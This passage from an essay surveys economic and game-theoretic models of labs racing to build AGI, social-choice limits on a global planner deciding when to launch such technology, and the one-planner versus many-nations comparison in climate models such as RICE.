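Information also increases the risk, a result that *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. If two teams are bitter enemies and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50%, compared with 67% when both capabilities are known. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to cut its precautions to the level needed to win.

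A planner would tell every team to choose full safety. This would slow all the teams equally, so the order of finish would not change. Delay also does no harm in this model, so all of the risk comes from the teams' failure to coordinate. That conclusion depends on the assumption about delay. The planner in Bostrom's later work, who counts the people who die while waiting, would accept some risk even without rivals.

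### Racing at a loss

In the original model, winning never has negative expected value for a team. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that firms may race even when achieving AGI does have negative expected value. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, and the risk that AGI proves disastrous rises. Beyond a critical market size, the firms still race even though they would be better off if none of them ever succeeded.

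A small example shows how this can be rational. Suppose $n$ firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, the race carries a 50% risk of doom, and doom costs each firm 30. A firm in the race can expect

$$\frac{50}{n}-15.$$

This is slightly positive with three firms and $-2.5$ with four. But if the race would be just as dangerous without the fourth firm, that firm gets $-15$ by staying out, since doom would affect it anyway. In an article from the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

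The critical size also matters for proposals to ration computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but below the critical size it also makes AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into precautions. Rationing could therefore raise the risk when there are only two careful firms, but lower it when there are many firms.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares a racer's decision to launch with a planner's. An AGI worth $V$ costs $I$ to deploy and turns out safe with probability $\pi$. Otherwise each of the two players loses $D$. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

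$$\text{leader: }\ \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad \text{follower: }\ -(1-\pi)D.$$

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and a player prefers to lead as soon as $V>I/\pi$. A planner who counts both players' losses waits until $V>[I+2(1-\pi)D]/\pi$. With $I=10$, $\pi=0.5$ and $D=100$, a player launches once AGI is worth 20, while the planner waits until it is worth 220. A player with no rival, who would compare launching with doing nothing, waits until it is worth 120. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the planner would wait until AGI was worth 2,020, but a player with a rival would still launch at 20. Tan calls the range in which a player launches at an expected loss, here between 20 and 120, the "suicide region".

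The size of the catastrophe makes no difference to a racer in Tan's model because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other launches with exactly the same chance of disaster. In the two-lab game, each lab's own speed adds to the risk, so the size of the catastrophe does affect its choice. If the labs in the mild version counted a catastrophe as a loss of 300, on top of the lost prize, restraint would become the best choice whatever the other did. Tan draws a similar contrast with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players decide whether to start a race, while Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

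A player that thinks its own AI is slightly more likely to be safe than its rival's can become more willing to launch as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Suppose it gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 45%. With $D=100$, its launch threshold falls from 20 to 10, because launching first now seems to protect the world from the rival's AI. With $D=200$, the threshold is zero. Both players can believe this about each other, in which case greater fear of disaster makes both launch sooner.

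Sharing the prize counteracts these effects. In the first set of numbers, promising the loser about 45% of the prize would raise the racer's threshold to the planner's 220. Sharing also works in the mild two-lab game. If the labs split the prize equally whatever their speeds, a lab that goes fast alone earns 45 instead of 49, and both go slowly.

### Restraint without a planner

In a model where two labs each choose once and simultaneously, neither can influence the other's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma reading of the AGI race partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Representing that effect requires a model in which labs observe each other and respond.

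In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, advances at a fixed speed $g$ that is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate $\lambda$ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard rate is kept constant here for simplicity, but it may also rise with the distance above the threshold. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit by a proportion $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion $\beta$.

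Two cutoffs separate the outcomes for firms that start level at the threshold:

- If $\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing, in which both advance exactly with the threshold, is not.
- If $\lambda$ lies between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, both are equilibria.
- If $\lambda>(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A racing firm gains $1-g$ more capability per unit of time than a pacing one. When both race, each firm's profit grows faster than when both pace by only $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. A firm that paces alone gives up more, $(1-g)\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, these two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that $g=0.9$, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because staying within the threshold then reduces growth much less.

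Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so a merged firm would race too. The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, so a planner for the two firms and a planner for humanity could give opposite advice. Ending the rivalry there would not help the people whose losses neither firm counts.

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, and they can sustain it by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this strategy works exactly when each firm earns more from permanent pacing than from permanent racing. They also find that if safety lags far enough behind at the start, the leader races forever even under this strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

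The threat is weaker when firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's internal capability becomes visible only when it deploys the system, after a lag. The firm can then race in secret during that lag and keep its lead after its rival notices and starts racing too. With the values above and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the formula for secret racing implies that pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 units of the model's time. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the longest lag it survives is only 0.09. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is moderate, because the risk of disaster then does little to deter cheating. At hazard rates above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag.

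*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, and that danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, not from existing systems. One of its examples shows how large the coordination gap can be. Technology raises the total profit available at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows. A single owner of both firms would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3. Two equally advanced rivals keep going until it reaches 0.8, because each also gains at a rate of 0.5 by taking customers from the other. The single owner's total risk of disaster is 22%. The rivals' risk is between 44% and 78%, depending on the equilibrium, and the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this case is at the upper end.

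Those figures assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms take long enough to find out, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is eventually certain. Fudenberg and Koh also depart slightly from shared rationality by letting each firm suspect that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. In their setting, two rational firms would both like to stop immediately. If each thinks it too likely that the other is crazy, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. At intermediate levels of suspicion, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

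Information mostly helps in *Racing to Ruin*, because a firm that learns its rival has stopped can stop as well. It hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learn who is ahead before making their only choice, so a close race pushes them to cut safety. But better monitoring in *Racing to Ruin* also tempts each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, this can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, though very fast monitoring restores it.

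### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the laboratory from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, three labs race through the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends half of its computing power on capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the best share is 0.06%, which lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 5.8%.

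Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much of it, which is why they can finish with so little research. Waiting also lets safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, as in the earlier paper. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three competing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. Gan then uses the model to calculate how the same labs would behave under other rules.

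To explain the difference, Gan asks how much hazard another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule the answer is 0.25% a month, which is the labs' discount rate. For a racing lab it is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi=3(0.25\%)+7.5\%(2)(0.5)\approx 8.3\%,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ the discount rate, $\kappa$ the competitive value of a month's head start, and $\pi$ the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. The first term is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term comes from the contest. Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's chance of winning, entirely at its rivals' expense, and a common rule gives no weight to that gain because some lab wins the prize in any case.

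Each force amplifies the other's effect. Removing the contest, so that speed no longer helped a lab win, would cut the risk from 75% to 12%. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard it added, the risk would fall to 33%. The share of the gap attributed to the contest depends on the order in which the forces are removed. It is 91% if the contest is removed first and 39% if it is removed second. Gan reports both figures and their average of 65%.

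One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. The risk falls by about 27% as much as it would under the common rule. According to UChicago Harris's more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is smaller.

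Extra safety work has a similar weakness. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share to 75% and the risk would be 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%. (For this reason Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, not to slow the race.)

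In theory, labs could reach the coordinated pace without any rule on speed if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full consequences of the research it added. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

The gap has the same direction in most of Gan's checks, but its size depends heavily on the scenario. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve in the main scenario is 47%. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads the labs to choose the research share that Gan assumed.

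The common rule is also a benchmark for the three labs only, and Gan doesn't call it a social optimum. It maximises the labs' joint stake and leaves out consumers and everyone else who would die in a catastrophe. Their deaths would be a reason for still more caution, but the benefits of earlier AI to people outside the labs would be a reason for less.

The models that give a risk of catastrophe both for one chooser and for several compare as follows.

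| Model | Risk with one chooser | Risk with separate choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lab game, mild | 2% | 18% |
| Two-lab game, serious | 2% | 2% or 75% |
| Two-lab game, extreme | 2% | 2% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter enemies | 0% | 50% to 67% |
| Fudenberg and Koh, contest example | 22% | 44% to 78% |
| Gan, three labs, dangerous scenario | 5.8% | 75% |
| Gan, three labs, milder scenario | 3.8% | 25% |

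None of these numbers estimates the real gap. They vary so much partly because the single planner has different objectives across the models. Delay has no downside for the planner in the first four rows, but it reduces profit in the last three, so the planner accepts more danger there.

### Why rational labs may not strike a deal

In the mild two-lab game, the labs have 82 to share if they race and 98 if they don't. Why wouldn't two rational labs agree to go slowly and divide the extra 16?

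James Fearon asked the same question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, an article from 1995. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is normally some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that rational leaders can still miss it for two main reasons. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve, together with an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping the settlement. (Fearon gave less weight to a third reason, that some things can't be divided, because one side can usually compensate the other.)

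Private information alone can prevent a deal, even though the labs would jointly gain 16 by avoiding a race. Suppose one lab has made a secret breakthrough and would win 80 of the prize even if both went fast. It expects $0.82\times80=65.6$ from a race and will accept nothing less. Its rival thinks they are level, so it expects 41 and won't accept less. Their demands total 106.6, but only 98 is available. If the rival knew the truth, it would expect just 16.4 from racing, and both would gain from a split of 70 and 28. The leading lab can say it is ahead, but a lab that wasn't ahead would say the same. It could prove its claim by showing its work, but that might help the rival catch up.

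Commitment is a problem even when the labs have no secrets from each other. If both agree to go slowly and share equally, either can raise its payoff from 49 to 72 by going fast while the other keeps to the agreement. A penalty of more than 23 would remove this incentive, but only if someone could detect the breach and collect the penalty.

Promises are even harder to rely on when relative strength changes. In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Suppose the leading lab accepts a pause in return for a share of 70, which leaves its rival 28. The rival catches up during the pause, so a race would now give each lab 41. The rival then has no reason to settle for 28 and asks for half. The leader can foresee this, so it may race while it is still ahead, even though both labs would do better if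 the rival could bind itself to the original terms.

Fearon's argument also suggests why large losses from racing may not be enough to produce an agreement. The more both sides lose by racing, the more they gain from a deal and the easier it is to satisfy both sides' demands, so in the example above a large enough surplus would cover the 106.6. But larger losses don't by themselves make the lab's claims believable or its promises binding. When an agreement involves many parties, each is also tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint, a problem economists have studied mostly in models of climate treaties.

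### Each lab is still one chooser

All these models replace one decision-maker with a few, but they still treat each lab or state as a single rational actor with one payoff. Tan's players are "sovereign agents", and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results for firms might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The actors in these models also know how the hazard depends on their choices, which nobody building advanced AI can claim to know.

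The assumption that each lab has one payoff can matter as much as the number of labs. In the serious version of the two-lab game, the owners of both labs would go slowly if they expected the other to. But each lab's managers might receive a bonus equal to whatever the lab wins above 40. If both labs go slowly, the managers have a 98% chance of a bonus of 10, worth 9.8 on average. If they go fast against a slow rival, they have a 50% chance of a bonus of 40, worth 20 on average. Against a fast rival, they can expect 2.5 from going fast and nothing from going slowly. The managers therefore go fast whatever the other lab does. Both labs going slowly is then no longer an equilibrium, and the risk is 75%, although the owners' payoffs haven't changed.

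A state may not behave as a single rational actor either. Its army and its finance ministry may want different things from AI, and a government that promises a ten-year pause may lose an election in the third year. The next government could be just as rational but have different aims, so a rival would need to know who will be making the decisions, as well as what they want, to predict the state's behaviour.

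## Whether humanity could have one consistent set of preferences

If a global council had full authority over a dangerous technology, and its members wanted only to do what humanity prefers, the rivalry in the race models would disappear. But the council would still need a goal. While a modeller can choose a planner's goal, the council would have to derive its own from the preferences of eight billion people, which may not combine into one consistent set.

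### A vote that goes in circles

Say the council must choose between launching the technology now, launching it in ten years ("later") and never launching it. Humanity is split into three blocs of equal size:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | Now | Later | Never |
| Wait | Later | Never | Now |
| Ban | Never | Now | Later |

The Ban bloc's odd-looking ranking makes sense for people who want no launch at all and think that delay would make one more dangerous. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes computer hardware improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.

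The council votes on the options in pairs. Hurry and Ban prefer now to later. Hurry and Wait prefer later to never. Wait and Ban prefer never to now. Each vote is two to one, and the results form a cycle, so whichever option the council picks, two thirds of humanity would prefer the same alternative.

The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the council first compares "now" with "later", "now" wins and then loses to "never". If it first compares "later" with "never", "later" wins and then loses to "now". The option left until last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda effectively makes the choice. If the council could reopen the question, it would keep changing its mind until it acted on a vote for "now", because a launch can't be undone.

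### Arrow's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure for combining people's rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which come to this in plain words:

- The procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle.
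- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second condition. Giving points for first, second and third place fails the last condition, because a voter can change the order of two leading options by moving one of them below a third option.

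The theorem is about what a procedure can guarantee before anyone knows what people want. It doesn't show that humanity's actual preferences form a cycle, and many sets of preferences don't. In the example, the cycle arises from the Ban bloc's ranking. If the options are ordered by date (now, later, never), the other two blocs like options less the further they lie from their favourite, but the Ban bloc likes the middle option least. If it ranked the options never, later, now, then "later" would beat both alternatives. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters all have "single-peaked" preferences like these, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite on top. Discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern, according to research that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. It might do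 so here, since the Ban bloc's ranking rests on a belief about hardware that evidence could change.

Another approach is to ask people how strongly they prefer one option to another. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives an example with five kindergarten children. Under option x, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, and a planner who sees only the rankings cannot tell that the fifth child has far more at stake.

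Peitler and Schlag resolve this by scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, placing the rest in between, and adding up the scores. Suppose the Hurry bloc gives "later" a score of 0.9, the Wait bloc gives "never" 0.5, and the Ban bloc gives "now" 0.2. The totals are then 1.9 for later, 1.5 for never and 1.2 for now, which gives a ranking without a cycle.

The result depends on which options set the scale. If the council rules out "never" and rescales the scores to the two remaining options, "now" beats "later" by two to one, although nobody has changed their mind. Scores based only on x and y would still favour the toys, by four to one. Peitler and Schlag's other version of the rule avoids both problems by using every possible outcome to set the scale, including ones not on offer, such as the death of each of the other children. Somebody then has to decide what counts as a possible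 outcome, and for a technology that might end in extinction or in lives of 1,400 years, that decision would largely determine the scores.

Any method of this kind has to compare strengths of preference between people, which Arrow thought made no sense. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's strength of preference separately isn't enough to escape Arrow's impossibility result. A less demanding alternative is for people to grade each option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", so that the council can rank the options by their median grade. Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had left out this possibility. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each label.

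### Harsanyi's planner

The best case for a planner comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose every person chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, the planner does the same, and the planner is indifferent whenever everybody else is. Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities (plus a constant, which makes no difference to any choice):

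$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \cdots + w_nu_n.$$

If the council tosses a coin between two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between the utilities the two options would give them. The planner's expected utility must also be halfway between the planner's utilities for the two options, and a weighted sum of people's utilities is the only kind of formula that always has this property.

So a planner who follows a few reasonable-looking rules has a single goal of the kind that planner models assume. However, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. With the scores above and equal weights, the planner launches later. If the Ban bloc counts double, never launching scores highest, at 2.5, against 1.9 for launching later and 1.4 for launching now. Peitler and Schlag's rule is one way to set the weights, but people who expect to lose under it would have reason to propose another.

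The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what goes wrong otherwise with the example of two gentlemen considering a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects

$$0.85(1)-0.15(5)=0.10$$

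from the duel, and both want to fight. A planner who weighs the two men equally gets a total of −4 whoever wins, so no view about which man is the better shot could make the duel worthwhile. The planner could agree with both of them only by counting one man's interests more than five times as heavily as the other's. Two governments that both welcome an arms race because each is confident of winning it are in much the same position.

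The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people reach the same conclusion for opposite reasons. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) also describes a general theorem behind such examples. Under some technical conditions, when people differ in both beliefs and values, a planner who is rational in the standard sense and follows every unanimous strict preference must take either its probabilities or its values from a single person. With a slightly stronger unanimity rule, no such planner can exist.

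Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society needn't follow unanimous preferences that rest on contradictory beliefs, so they require the planner to respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The planner's values are then a weighted sum of individual values, and its beliefs are a weighted average of individual beliefs. This makes a single rational planner possible again, but that planner may do the opposite of what every person wants, as it would with the duel. That seems right for the two gentlemen, but a world council that overruled all of humanity because it thought their reasons were inconsistent would struggle to justify calling the result humanity's choice.

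Averaging beliefs can also go wrong. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls and put it back, and neither sees the other's draw. Both then report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer who hears both reports should conclude that the total is two, which is even. Experts on a new technology may similarly hold different evidence, in which case a council would need to know why they believe what they do.

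Vaguer beliefs can make agreement easier. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe an earlier result for people who consider a range of probabilities plausible and prefer an option only if it does better at every probability in that range. A planner can then respect unanimity and give weight to everyone as long as at least one probability falls within every person's range. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% to 20% and at 10% to 60% could share a planner. If one group's range stopped at 5% and the other's began at 50%, the planner would have to ignore somebody's values. But Kurata and Nakamura's own theorem adds the requirement that if nobody considers one option at least as good as another, the planner shouldn't either. The planner then can't take everybody's values into account unless everyone has the same single probability,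 even if they all have the same range.

A different approach is to let people bet on their disagreements. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, more than the 20 from an equal split. A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this. Critch and Russell prove that an agent serving people with different beliefs should in general shift weight over time towards those whose predictions come true.

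A treaty on AI could similarly give more say to the countries whose forecasts of accidents turned out best. But the most important disagreement is about extinction, and a country that correctly predicted it would not survive to gain influence. Countries that lost influence would also be tempted to leave, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

### Whether a group can be an agent

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts and reasons. Suppose a council of three has agreed to launch a technology if, and only if, it is safe enough and waiting would lead to many deaths.

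| | Safe enough? | Waiting costly? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for launching and still votes against launching. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general version of it for sets of logically connected questions. They showed that no procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of views if it accepts any consistent views from the members, treats all members alike and handles every question in the same way.

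List and Pettit nevertheless argue, most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011), that a group can be a genuine agent if it is organised in the right way. It has to stop deciding every question by the same kind of vote. The council could vote on the two conditions and accept whatever follows from them, in which case it launches even though two of its three members oppose launching. It could also take a provisional vote, point out the contradiction and ask the members to reconsider. Either way, the group can end up with a view that most of its members don't share, which is partly why List and Pettit treat it as an agent in its own right.

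This kind of organisation depends on members voting honestly and accepting results that go against them. If the council votes only on the conditions, Member B can prevent the launch by pretending to think the technology unsafe. A court or a company board can often meet these requirements because it has rules about who belongs, which questions are open and when a decision is final. Humanity as a whole has no such rules. On List and Pettit's account it could adopt them, so disagreement among people doesn't by itself rule out a global agent. But that agent's decisions would depend on the procedure as well as on what people think, so an analyst couldn't work them out from humanity's preferences alone.

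### The old, the young and consent

People who agree on all the facts can still want different things from a technology. Bostrom thinks the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence because they may not live through a long wait, and so should the poor and the miserable because they have less to lose and more to gain than people with comfortable lives.

Bostrom's timing model illustrates the size of this conflict. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and each person's death rate before launch is constant. Someone with 10 years left then maximises their life expectancy if the launch happens after about four months, when the risk is still 48%. For someone with 60 years left, the best date is almost 13 years away, when the risk has fallen to 13%.

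These preferences conflict, but they would not produce a cycle, so the group could still rank the dates consistently. In the model, each person's life expectancy rises until their best date and falls after it, so preferences are single-peaked and a majority vote would settle on the middle voter's best date. The conflict does make the choice of weights more important. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off generally brings the best date forward. But if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, the young have the most to lose, and the best date moves considerably later.

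The model deals with what would be good for people, which may differ from what they want. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that an old person may prefer a later date for a grandchild's sake, and that people may care about future generations or misjudge their own interests. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the difference is much too large for a footnote. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question outrageous rather than answer 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, not a survey result, but nothing in the model contradicts it.

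Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and Häggström concedes that this requirement may be too much to ask, but he considers "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum. Consent would then limit what the planner may do, however good the consequences look, instead of counting as one more preference in the sum.

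A majority requirement still has to specify the alternative to launching. In the example of the three blocs, two thirds of humanity would consent to a launch now if the alternative were a launch in ten years, but two thirds would refuse if the alternative were no launch. The natural baseline is that nothing happens without permission. Against that baseline, launching now fails and launching in ten years passes, and the cycle does no harm as long as nobody then holds a vote between the two.

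### Agreeing on aims and acting anyway

Even people who share all their aims can do worse than a single decision-maker if each of them is able to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning actors, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each makes an honest estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm, and acts if the answer is yes. If the step is in fact harmful and each of $N$ actors has an independent chance $p$ of misjudging it, the chance that somebody acts is

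$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With ten actors who each have a 10% chance of error, this is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. With 20 actors it is 88%. A single planner with the same judgement would make the mistake only 10% of the time. Nobody in the group is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone. (If all ten relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 10%.)

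One historical example is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. If ten countries must all ratify a useful treaty and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty fails 65% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore prevent reckless launches but also block many worthwhile projects.

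Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. One of several ways they suggest to follow it is for the actors to share and discuss their evidence. This is sometimes impractical, and with a dangerous virus, the evidence may be what they need to keep secret. They may also still disagree after the discussion.

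Actors who can't communicate can still correct for the curse by asking how good the step would look if everyone else had decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction, offering less because the winner is usually the person who most overestimated the item's worth. In one of the paper's calculations, where the typical error and the typical value of a project are both 1, each of two actors should proceed only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. To make this correction, actors need to know roughly how many others there are and be good at reasoning about probability, which Bostrom and colleagues doubt most people are.

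The actors can also leave the decision to the group. If the ten actors in the example hold a majority vote, at least six must make the same mistake for the harmful step to go ahead, which has a chance of about one in 7,000. Even letting one person decide, chosen arbitrarily by height, would return the risk to 10%. Existing laws can serve this purpose within a country, but if each country follows only its own law, the curse reappears between countries, and the most permissive one decides.

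Deciding who should vote is harder. Limiting the vote to those able to carry out the project may bias the result towards going ahead, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means. It also excludes everyone else the project would affect. A country might also vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result.

The principle would sometimes prevent good actions too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not clear whether following the principle throughout history would have made the world better. But they suggest that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little more unilateral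 action helped them. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their admission. The historical record is an especially poor guide to existential risks, because no one would be left to record a unilateral act that destroyed humanity.

How well the principle works also depends on how many people follow it. If just one of the ten actors resolves never to act alone, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step falls only from 65% to 61%.

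## Climate economics: one planner compared with many nations

Economists have compared one planner with many nations in climate models since the 1990s. These models use data on real economies, and researchers can now compare their results with decades of actual policy.

### One model, two solutions

*A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) introduced RICE, a model that divides the world into ten regions. RICE is based on DICE, which treats the world as a single economy with one planner. In RICE, each region's output produces carbon dioxide (CO2), which warms the planet and reduces output everywhere, and each region can pay to cut its own emissions.

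The United States, Japan, China, the European Union and the former Soviet Union each count as one decision-maker. The other regions are groups of countries, mostly of similar size. One group has 38 members, so its representative country considers only 1/38 of the group's benefit from cutting emissions. This preserves the temptation to free-ride by enjoying other countries' cuts without making one's own.

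In the cooperative solution, all countries cut emissions in the way that is most efficient for the world. To find the non-cooperative solution, the computer calculates the best cut for one region while holding the other regions' cuts fixed. It repeats this for each region in turn until it reaches an equilibrium, where no region would gain by changing its cut.

| | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|
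| Cut in world emissions in 2000 | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Average carbon tax in 2000, per ton of carbon | $6.19 | $0.24 |
| Warming avoided by 2100 | 0.22°C | 0.09°C |
| Net gain over having no policy | $344 billion | $43 billion |

Nations acting separately therefore get about an eighth of the possible gain. Their tax is a twenty-fifth of the cooperative one, but they still make about a quarter of the cuts, because the first cuts are the cheapest.

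*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives a simple rule for how far national carbon prices fall below the price a global planner would set. The planner would set the price equal to the social cost of carbon, which is the harm that one more ton of emissions does to the whole world. If damage is proportional to output, a country with 20% of world output suffers 20% of that harm, so acting alone it sets its price at 20% of the planner's. The average national price, weighted by output, is the planner's price multiplied by the sum of the squared output shares. That sum is 10% for ten equal countries and about 12% for the real world.

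Under this rule, the average price also depends heavily on treating large powers as unitary actors. If ten equal countries each split into two, the average price would halve. Nordhaus and Yang make the same point about China breaking up, or the United States leaving environmental policy to its states.

The planner in RICE gives more weight to people with higher consumption. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a planner who weighed everyone equally would mostly want to move money from rich countries to poor ones. Nordhaus and Yang chose the weights to prevent this. Income per person in China was about 2% of the American level in 1990, so their formula gives an American roughly 50 times the weight of a Chinese person. They say they are not endorsing the existing distribution, only looking for efficient emissions cuts that don't change it.

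Even so, the United States does worse under cooperation. It gains $2.9 billion when every nation acts alone and $0.8 billion in the cooperative solution, while the group of mostly developing countries gains $225 billion. Those countries could pay the United States to take part and still be much better off, but the cooperative solution includes no such payments. Without them, carrying out its share of the efficient plan would be a bad choice for an American government that cared only about its own citizens.

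### One carbon price for the whole world

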